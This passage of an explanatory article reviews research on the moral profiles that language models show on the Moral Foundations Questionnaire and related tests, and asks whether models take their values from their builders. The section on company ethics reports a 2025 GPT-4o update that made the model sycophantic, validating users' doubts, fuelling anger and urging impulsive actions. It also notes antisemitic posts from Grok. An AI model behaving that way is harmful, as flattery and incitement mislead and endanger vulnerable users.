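(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 0.12

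A rule would be stronger evidence of a libertarian moral profile if few other teams had a reason to adopt it. An example would be an instruction to criticize rent control or progressive taxes unprompted, since it would annoy many customers and give no legal protection. It would also conflict with OpenAI's default of objectivity and Anthropic's preference for balance on contested questions.

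## What moral profiles do AI models show when tested?

Most language models that researchers have tested score high on care and fairness and much lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), they answer like liberals but give higher ratings to everything, and almost none has the low care score that a libertarian profile requires. Researchers have tested models on liberty less often, and those tests mostly cover domination in private life, not taxes or property. Models' answers also change with irrelevant details, such as the order of the options.

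### How researchers question a model

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a number) and then picking one, partly at random. This means it can give different answers to the same question, so researchers usually ask each question many times and average the answers.

Some researchers read the probabilities directly instead. Suppose a model has to rate an act from 0 to 4, and it assigns a probability of 70% to a 3, 20% to a 4 and 10% to a 2. Its expected rating is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.1, which the researcher can calculate from a single query. Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities, so studies that depend on them leave out Claude.

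Researchers ask models the same question in several ways to check whether wording affects the answers. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each in six versions that combined three question templates with both orders of the two possible actions. They averaged the answers across versions and measured how much they differed. Most models chose the sensible action in clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, but most had no firm preference in ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life.

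Another method is forced choice, where the model must pick the worse of two violations. This prevents it from rating everything as extremely wrong, but leaves it no way to rate the two as equally bad.

Refusals and unusable answers can leave gaps in the results even when researchers repeat the questions. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave the MFQ and six other questionnaires to nine models, five times each in Chinese and in English. If a model refused or gave an unusable answer, the researchers asked again, up to five times in total, and kept the first valid answer. Even so, 15.3% of the MFQ answers were missing, with higher rates for loyalty (26.7%) and sanctity (21.7%). Across all seven questionnaires, missing answers ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

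Some refusals are sensible, since a model has no country to be proud of. But a loyalty score that leaves out the questions a model refused to answer is hard to compare with a human score.

### Ratings of concrete violations

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) is the broadest comparison of developers. Kirgis gave 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, including some about liberty, to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Among them were GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all of which now have successors. Each model rated how wrong an act was from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis compared these ratings with those of Americans in a 2015 survey that he describes as nationally representative.

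On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the public did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. They differed most from the public on loyalty. Kirgis interprets this as a liberal slant. The care result supports that interpretation, because a model with a libertarian profile should rate liberty violations severely and care violations mildly, and these models rated both more severely than the public did.

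The liberty result is weaker evidence than it seems, because both liberals and libertarians can condemn the acts in the liberty vignettes, such as a man telling his fiancée she must switch to his political party.

Using a principal component analysis, Kirgis found that models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings. The largest source of variation was mostly how severely models rated loyalty violations, which OpenAI's models rated especially mildly. The second largest separated models that rated sanctity violations severely from models that rated fairness and liberty violations severely. Ratings from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek models were closer to the public's than those from newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

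xAI's models also used the language of care and fairness less often when they explained their ratings. If any of the six developers had models with libertarian weights, xAI would be the likeliest candidate. But resembling the American public isn't the same as resembling libertarians, who score well below politically moderate Americans on care.

For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the public. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. The trend on care was therefore away from the libertarian profile.

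Training for honesty may explain the loyalty result. One of the loyalty vignettes describes an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty in such cases, and that developers train their models to be honest. He calls his results preliminary because he had few vignettes for each foundation and only one human sample. The principal component analysis may also have left out some of the models and vignettes, since his description of it mentions 16 sets of responses and 100 questions.

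### Choosing the worse of two violations

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used the same vignettes for a forced-choice test of five newer models. They separated physical from emotional care, which gave seven kinds of violation and 21 possible pairs. They presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, and read the probability of each choice directly.

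When the researchers averaged over severity and order, all five models except Llama 4 had a consistent ranking. In the table, 1 is the violation the model treated as worst.

| Violation | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical care | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liberty | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sanctity | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fairness | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Emotional care | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
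| Authority | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

All four models put liberty above fairness and emotional care, which is slightly more libertarian than Kirgis's results would suggest. They also put physical care above liberty, which doesn't fit a libertarian profile. But the paired vignettes weren't equally severe. People had rated the physical-care violations as worse than the loyalty violations at every level, so part of the ranking may reflect how bad the particular acts were.

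The ranking also does not hold across the separate results. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or the inconsistencies in it, in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, physical care ranked first for Grok with the vignettes in one order and sixth with the order reversed.

Averaging results across the two orders can hide this kind of bias. Suppose a model picks the physical-care violation 95% of the time when it comes first, but only 40% when it comes second. The model's choice depends on the order, but the 67.5% average looks like a moderate preference for avoiding physical harm.

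Wasson and colleagues therefore tested whether each set of choices could come from any ranking. If a model treats A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, it should treat A as worse than C. In 36 of 60 sets, the model's more likely choices met this condition for every group of three. Only eight sets met it when the researchers required every choice to have a probability of at least 90%, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

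All five models answered without the step-by-step reasoning that many current systems can do first. Reasoning might make their choices more consistent, but the test can't show whether it would.

### Scores on the MFQ

The MFQ allows the most direct comparison because libertarians took it too. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the questionnaire to 15 models from the same six developers, asking each question ten times. The table compares the models' average scores with those of the human groups, using the same measure of distance as for the IT engineers.

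| Group | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Distance from the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 AI models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | – |
| Liberals | 3.68 | 3.76 | 2.14 | 2.12 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Moderates | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 | 1.27 |
| Libertarians | 2.73 | 3.09 | 2.25 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.06 |
| Conservatives | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 3.00 | 2.27 |

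The models' average care score is 1.38 points above that of libertarians and 0.43 above that of liberals. Their fairness score is 1.32 points above libertarians' and 0.65 above liberals'. The models also score higher than both groups on loyalty and authority, by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and on sanctity, by about 0.6 points, but they score well below conservatives on all three.

The models rated everything about half a point higher than liberals did. Subtracting each group's average across the five foundations leaves the models 0.23 from liberals, 1.04 from libertarians and 2.27 from conservatives. The average model therefore ranks and spaces the five foundations almost exactly as liberals do. The models are closest to liberals with or without this subtraction, whereas the result for IT engineers depends on it.

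Of the 15 models, 13 scored above the liberal average on care. Even Grok 4, which scored 3.97, was closer to liberals (a distance of 0.86) than to libertarians (1.81), despite xAI's permissive instructions.

The one exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 2.00 on care, 3.00 on fairness, 2.00 on loyalty, 2.00 on authority and 2.50 on sanctity. Its care score is below the libertarian average, and libertarians are the nearest human group. But it doesn't have the libertarian pattern, because it scored higher on sanctity than on care, while libertarians score lowest on sanctity.

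The scores also look odd. The averages for care, loyalty and authority are all exactly 2.00, with a standard error of zero, and just two answers, a 2 and a 4, would produce the reported fairness score and its standard error. So the model may have refused most of the questions. Shao and colleagues asked again after refusals and were missing only about 3% of this model's answers across their seven questionnaires. They found that it scored relatively high on concern for others.

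The other models in the study likewise generally scored higher on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and sanctity, though it left the most questions unanswered.

Unlike the MFQ's fairness scale, the MFQ-2 could show whether models favour equality or proportionality. Researchers have used it on models, but for other purposes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared ordinary models with deliberately misaligned ones, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used the six foundations as adjustable training goals. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested how well models represent different cultures, wrongly lists liberty as one of the six foundations.

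### Why early models looked conservative

The opposite claim, that language models have conservative morals, comes from *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave the MFQ to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, asking each question 50 times and taking the most common answer. They then compared the scores with those of people in the United States and South Korea, and found that most of the models were closest to a conservative group.

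These models are several generations old. The comparison also makes a model with no clear moral preferences look more like conservatives than liberals, because conservatives have similar, middling scores on all five foundations. A model that answered at random would average about 2.5 on each foundation. That is 1.36 from the conservative averages in the table, 2.13 from the liberal ones and only 1.38 from the libertarian ones, so random answers can look libertarian too.

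The exception in the 2023 study was DaVinci3, a version of GPT-3 that the researchers believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback. It scored closest to moderate Koreans. The models in the later studies are chatbots that had much more of this training, and they score far from the middle of the scale on care and fairness. The training may explain the change, but the old and new models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

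### What "left-libertarian" means

In 2023 Jochen Hartmann and two colleagues tested ChatGPT on political statements, including some from German elections, and called it "left-libertarian". Later studies have described other chatbots in the same way. "Libertarian" has a different meaning in these studies, so they don't contradict the MFQ results.

The label "left-libertarian" comes from political tests with two axes, one running from left to right on economic questions and the other from authoritarian to libertarian on social questions. "Libertarian" here means socially permissive and has nothing to do with free markets. Someone who wants to legalise drugs and raise taxes to pay for hospitals would score as left-libertarian on these tests, but would usually count as a liberal in American surveys.

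A chatbot that scores as left-libertarian roughly values lifestyle liberty highly and economic liberty little. The libertarians studied by Iyer and colleagues would score differently, since they placed themselves slightly to the right of conservatives on economic issues. The result is therefore evidence against chatbots having the full libertarian profile.

Newer results on economics are similar. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 multi-turn role-play scenarios and scored the political traits in their answers out of 20. The models averaged 17.0 on egalitarianism and 16.4 on collective responsibility, but 6.1 on deference to authority and 7.1 on attachment to tradition. Libertarians would also score low on authority and tradition, but they would presumably score much lower than the models on collective responsibility.

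The models mostly gave similar answers and differed clearly only on moral certainty, where Grok scored 17.9 and Claude 10.0. Grok's answers may therefore sound more distinctive than its political values are.

Shao and colleagues also measured opposition to equality between groups, and most of the nine models they tested scored low on it. Kimi-K2, from a Chinese developer, scored highest. Most models scored high on impartial beneficence, the view that people should help strangers even when it requires personal sacrifice. Neither measure covers taxes or property, but both results would be surprising in a model that weighed moral concerns as libertarians do.

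Grok may still differ from other models on particular policies. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the positions of six models on 107 proposals from Swedish politics. Claude's positions had an average correlation of 0.82 with those of the other five models, while Grok's had an average of only 0.63. Grok was mildly against introducing a third legal gender (−0.46), while the others averaged +0.83. It also strongly supported repealing the law on legal gender recognition (+1.92, compared with +0.79 for the others), a position close to that of two right-wing parties. Grok was more socially conservative than the other models on these two proposals, the opposite of what one would expect from a libertarian.

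None of these tests used the economic liberty items, so their results can't be compared directly with the libertarian average of 4.27.

### Can a questionnaire measure a model's morals?

A trivial change in wording can reverse a model's apparent moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. With the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", Llama 2 seemed to favour groups including men, the elderly and passengers. When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of its preferences reversed. With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, so the reversed preferences mostly came from a habit of choosing (B).

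Llama 2 was a small model from 2023, and newer models may be steadier. But when Shao and colleagues reworded their instructions without changing the meaning, MFQ scores changed the most of the seven questionnaires they used. They ran the two versions about two months apart, so model updates may have caused some of the change.

The language of the questions also affects the scores. In the same study, switching from English to Chinese tended to raise scores on loyalty, authority and sanctity and lower them on fairness. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested models in six languages and found large differences on every foundation except care, which stayed fairly high in most languages. The paper therefore doesn't treat the MFQ as direct evidence of a model's moral orientation.

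These problems affect some results more than others. If models' answers were mostly noise, their scores should be close to the middle of the scale. The average care score of 4.11 is far from the middle, and high care appears across developers, languages and methods. The models Kirgis tested also scored higher than the public on care and fairness and lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and the models given the MFQ differ from moderate Americans in the same directions. The order of loyalty, authority and sanctity is much less certain.

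A more difficult objection is that a model may give answers that sound good without acting on them. Scherrer and colleagues preferred concrete scenarios to questionnaires about abstract rules, because such questionnaires assume a respondent with agency and it is debatable whether models have any. Kirgis reports that José Luiz Nunes and three colleagues (2024) gave models both the MFQ and the vignettes and found significant inconsistencies between the two. For example, a model might rate loyalty as hardly relevant to right and wrong and then condemn a disloyal employee. People are inconsistent too, but their inconsistencies partly cancel out in averages over thousands of people, while a model's score comes from a single system.

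A model can also take on a different profile when someone asks it to. Costa and colleagues had their models answer the MFQ while playing 100 different characters. When playing one of them, the models averaged 2.91 on care, 3.51 on fairness, 1.63 on loyalty, 1.64 on authority and 1.02 on sanctity. That profile is slightly closer to that of libertarians (a distance of 0.99) than to that of liberals (1.13). A company could therefore make its chatbot's profile somewhat libertarian by giving it a short character description, whatever the model's default profile.

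When asked the same question repeatedly in these roles, Claude models gave nearly the same rating each time, while the answers of Grok, DeepSeek and Llama models varied about 30 times as much. A single libertarian answer from Grok is therefore weaker evidence of how the model usually answers than the same answer from Claude.

Only a few studies compare a model's questionnaire scores with its behavior. Abdulhai and colleagues wrote prompts that raised GPT-3's score on one foundation at a time, then asked the model how much it would give to the charity Save the Children. It gave 39% less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. If the care score measured a tendency to help children in need, one would expect the care prompt to produce the larger donation. The donations were hypothetical and each prompt had only 20 trials, but the result is a good reason not to predict generosity from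 a care score.

Role-played conversations, like those in *PoliticsBench*, are closer to ordinary use than a rating scale, and they confirm the egalitarian leaning. But a model playing a part may express the character's views, and the researchers choose the topics. Conversations with real users would be better evidence, especially those where someone wants help with something lawful but dangerous to himself. If a model that scored 4.11 for care on a questionnaire helped a man plan a dangerous fast and simply wished him luck, the score would describe its morals poorly.

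## Do an AI system's values come from the people who build it?

The models that took the MFQ averaged 4.11 on care, while the predicted score from the survey of working engineers is 3.42 for a typical man in IT and about 3.8 for a woman. The comparison is loose because few of those engineers can have worked on such models, but it suggests that something besides the builders' own morals raises the models' scores.

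Builders could still influence a model's values at several points, and different people make the decisions at each.

| Step | Who decides | How a builder's morals could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training text | Research and data staff | Which texts they include or filter out |
| Writing behaviour rules | Research, policy and legal staff, then executives | What the rules allow or discourage |
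| Selecting and instructing raters | The developer and its contractors | Whom they hire, and what they tell raters to count as a good answer |
| Training the model that scores answers | Research staff | Which existing model they start from, and how many ratings they collect |
| Deciding what ships | Managers and executives | Which faults they think justify a delay |

Staff have the most direct control over the behaviour rules. But a document like OpenAI's is a poor guide to anyone's morals, because so many people contribute to it, for many commercial and legal reasons. No study seems to have examined the moral profiles of the people who write these rules. Researchers know more about training text, raters and scoring models.

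### The text a model learns from

A language model first learns to predict text from a collection too large for anyone to read. Developers call the result a base model, which they then train to behave as an assistant.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of open-source models and classified the political texts by leaning. All the datasets leaned left. The political stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' answers, and most base models already showed this correlation.

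A team could therefore build a liberal-sounding model without being liberal. A libertarian engineer who collects the same web pages as everyone else will probably get much the same base model. He could filter the text to suit his views, but he would have to do so deliberately and on a huge scale. The study covers only models whose developers publish their data, so it can't show what the largest commercial developers filter out.

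Later training matters too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites research in which base models started near the political centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. This is compatible with the correlation that Ceron and colleagues found, because a base model's positions can follow its training data from issue to issue and still be near the centre on average.

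### Do raters' morals affect their ratings?

Developers pay raters to judge text or AI answers, and use the judgements in training. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters' moral foundations affect what they call offensive. The study recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 items, mostly social media comments, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and then took the MFQ-2.

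Care had the clearest effect. A person who scored one point above the national average on care typically rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for sanctity. Differences in care and sanctity also explained part of the gap between regions, while the other four foundations had no significant effect on that gap.

These effects are small. Suppose a company replaced its raters with people who scored a full point lower on care, roughly the gap between libertarians and liberals on the older questionnaire. If the relationship is causal, the average rating would fall by 0.14, about a tenth of the ratings' standard deviation. Moving the work to another part of the world could matter more. Participants from Arab countries gave an average rating of 1.19 and those from Australia and New Zealand 0.80, a gap almost three times the size of that drop.

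Region, however, accounted for just 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country for 2.9%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%. The care score explains only a little of why some individuals were stricter than others.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe the data in *D3CODE* as a public resource for training and testing models. They sorted the raters into six groups by the similarity of their MFQ-2 scores, then divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders. A result above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Four groups were close to 1, one reached 1.46, and the group with the lowest scores on most foundations was at 0.75. People who all score low on the foundations, as libertarians tend to, therefore don't necessarily agree on what is offensive.

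Raters agreed poorly in every group, scoring between 0.07 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because the researchers picked half of the comments on the grounds that earlier raters had probably disagreed about them. Ordinary rating work would include more clear cases, where a rater's morals presumably matter less.

Most raters are not technology company employees. Davani and colleagues note that the online workforce that labels data comes disproportionately from the Global South. A developer's employees can influence the ratings only indirectly, through recruitment and instructions, and instructions have a limited effect. In the Davani study, giving half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them.

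Rating a comment is also different from judging a chatbot's advice to a man who wants to fast. The study suggests that raters' outlooks can affect a finished product, because popular tools for detecting toxic language agreed more with participants who came from some regions or held some moral values than with others. But the researchers did not compare a chatbot trained on high-care raters' ratings with one trained on low-care raters' ratings.

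### The model that scores answers

Raters can't judge every answer a chatbot might give, so developers use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually build the reward model from an existing language model, which may already have its own leanings.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary. In an earlier test of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same ratings, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based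 model to variations of "Freedom".

The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about agency (achieving one's own goals), such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favored words about communion (relationships), such as "friends" and "love". The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which is consistent with the same preferences. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43. The base models showed the same difference before they were trained on ratings.

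Apart from the word "freedom", the result doesn't look libertarian. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models also ranked words about fairness and authority higher than Gemma-based models did. Even their ten top-scoring words included more about communion (3.7 on average) than about agency (2.3). High rankings for words about success and skill are closer to the Schwartz value of achievement than to either kind of liberty.

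The starting model can affect the finished chatbot in two ways, as a standard formula shows:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly training follows the reward. Suppose a model starts out three times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", the reward model scores "Love" one point higher, and β is 1. After training, the model is still slightly more likely to answer "Freedom", by a ratio of 3 × e^(−1) ≈ 1.1. If the reward model has inherited some of the same leaning and scores "Love" only half a point higher, the ratio falls only to about 1.8, and the raters' preference for "Love" has much less effect.

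To test whether more ratings would remove the leaning, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons between answers, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but did not close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though its training method may preserve more of the original model.

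A developer that builds on another company's model inherits some of that model's leanings, whatever the developer's own staff believe. The study is good evidence that models pass leanings to the models built on them, but not that the leanings come from people. It traces the difference to the base models without identifying what in Meta's or Google's training produced it. One-word answers are also weak evidence of how a chatbot handles a real request.

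### How companies filter employees' values

An employee who wants a model to behave differently has to persuade other people in the company. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people who handled ethical questions, most of them as part of their job, at large technology companies with offices in California. One interviewee said that companies reward employees for revenue, product launches and user engagement such as clicks. Those who worked on ethics often discussed how to get some measure of it into annual staff reviews.

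Several interviewees described ethics as a way to limit risk. One said it never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". Another said that as companies mature, responsibility moves from engineering managers who act for ethical reasons to boards, senior executives and lawyers who worry about liability. A third said an internal debate over whether to accept a client's project had been more about "mechanics and politics" than about ethics.

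An engineer's care score may therefore have little effect on a release. Suppose she thinks a chatbot encourages dangerous diets. To delay the release, she may have to argue that the company could face lawsuits or bad publicity, and an executive with a much lower care score might accept that argument. A libertarian engineer's objection to a paternalistic rule would also be weaker unless he could show that the rule drove customers away.

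Employees have some power. Metcalf and colleagues note that engineers had begun to insist on a right to refuse projects they objected to. Maile, Brooks and colleagues are more optimistic in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (2025), for which they interviewed 30 employees of five British technology businesses in 2021 and 2022. They distinguish the values a company announces from those it acts on, and their interviewees thought values could guide conduct when a company practised them. But the researchers recruited through senior directors and human resources staff, which probably favoured companies with something good to report. The five included an internet provider and a recruitment start-up, so their experience may not apply to AI developers.

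Neither study measured anyone's moral foundations. The people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed may also notice obstacles more than their coworkers do, because their job is to overcome them. The interviews are evidence of how a company could filter out its employees' values, but not of how much it does.

A model can also acquire traits that nobody in the company wanted. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Maile and colleagues point out that the engineers had intended none of this. The engineers probably failed to predict what their training would do, but anyone who inferred their morals from the model would have concluded that they cared little about vulnerable users.

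### Do models resemble their creators?

The best-known evidence that an AI system's values come from its builders is in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. They chose this method over political questionnaires, which can produce unnatural answers. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also tagged each figure with causes such as free markets or minority rights, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

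Models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West differed in mostly predictable ways. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

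The "creators" in the title are companies and regions, not individual employees. The researchers say that they did not aim to identify the causes of the differences, and there are at least three besides staff morals:

- **Language.** The same model gave different assessments in different languages, although the same people had built it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even this isn't a pure effect of language, because translation also changes the wording.
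- **Law.** China requires its developers to build socialist values into their models. A developer who admires a Hong Kong activist still has to obey.
- **Customers.** Alibaba's model was more favourable to figures linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups than other Chinese models were, while Baidu's favoured those linked to central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba is aiming at an international market and Baidu at a Chinese one.

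The American results fit poorly with the idea that a model's values resemble those of its company's leader. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which few people would guess from the companies' reputations. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some differences may come from how models use the rating scale.

Two later studies found less evidence that models reflect their creators' values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the MFQ-2 answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people. All 20 models answered more like the American people, and the Chinese models did so no less than the American ones. On 19 questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, the Chinese models leaned less towards American answers, but the difference was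 only about a tenth of the overall leaning.

The MFQ-2 result is less striking than it sounds because the questionnaire separated the two nationalities poorly. Even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The models' leaning towards Americans was much stronger, however.

Barmettler tested the claim about creators with a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates. He gave it to 66 models from five countries and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models clustered on the centre-left, and their country of origin did not predict their position (*p* = 0.87).

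Barmettler then asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, giving them the government's summaries. This time, most of the eight models he analysed agreed more with centrist parties than with the left. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. Neither Musk's politics nor a libertarian profile would predict that, and Barmettler interprets it as an aversion to change.

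These studies don't directly contradict Buyl and colleagues. Chinese law gives a developer strong reasons to control what a model writes about Hong Kong activists, but hardly any to control what it writes about Swiss health insurance. A model could therefore reflect its creators' situation on a few sensitive subjects and resemble competing models on everything else.

### Moving a model's values on purpose

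Developers can change a model's values deliberately, though the size of the change depends heavily on the method. Haslett and colleagues told models that they were from China or the United States. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, this increased the similarity between the models' MFQ-2 answers and those of people from that country by only 0.014, from an average of about 0.21. Asking in that country's language added only 0.017.

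Fuller character descriptions have a greater effect. In the role-play study by Costa and colleagues, these descriptions lowered the models' average care score by 1.2 points, more than the gap between liberals and libertarians.

Training can give a model a more lasting preference. To test their measurements, Christian and colleagues made an "authoritarian" version of a small Gemma model by training it to favour ten words from a list of virtues related to authority. Their preferred measure detected the change better than the alternatives. The training changed the model's choice of words, but they did not test whether the model would also give more weight to authority in a moral decision.

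Developers have also tried to shape models' values outside the laboratory. A European project, OpenGPT-X, designed its model Teuken to reflect European values better than models centred on English do. In the comparison by Buyl and colleagues, Teuken's answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers at the progressive end. That fits the design, but nobody can say how much of the difference the developers caused without an otherwise identical model that lacked the European training. xAI's instruction to Grok about politically incorrect claims is another documented attempt, but the antisemitic posts that followed don't measure a change in moral weights.

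All these methods work whatever the developer believes. A socialist could write a libertarian character description for a client, and a libertarian could train a model to praise obedience. Successful steering therefore shows that developers can set a model's values, but not that their own values enter it unintentionally.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have measured both developers' moral foundations and those of the model they trained. Such a study could give the same questionnaire to staff at several companies and to their models, and report separate results for the people who choose data, write rules, instruct raters and approve releases. It would have to include the liberty items as well as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ).

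That study would be unlikely to give a firm conclusion even if every employee took part, because the number of companies matters more than the number of employees. With the six developers whose models have taken the MFQ, the correlation between staff and model scores would need to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. A high correlation could also come from shared customers, or from companies hiring people who already like their products.

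An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could recruit raters with libertarian profiles and raters with liberal ones, have both groups compare the same pairs of answers, and train a separate chatbot on each group's judgements, keeping everything else the same. At 40 comparisons per person, matching the 77,000 that Christian and colleagues used in one run would take about 1,900 raters in each group. Researchers could also ask libertarian and liberal teams of engineers to write behaviour rules for the same base model. In both experiments, they could then test the chatbots on the requests about the dangerous fast and rent control, where the two profiles predict the most different answers.
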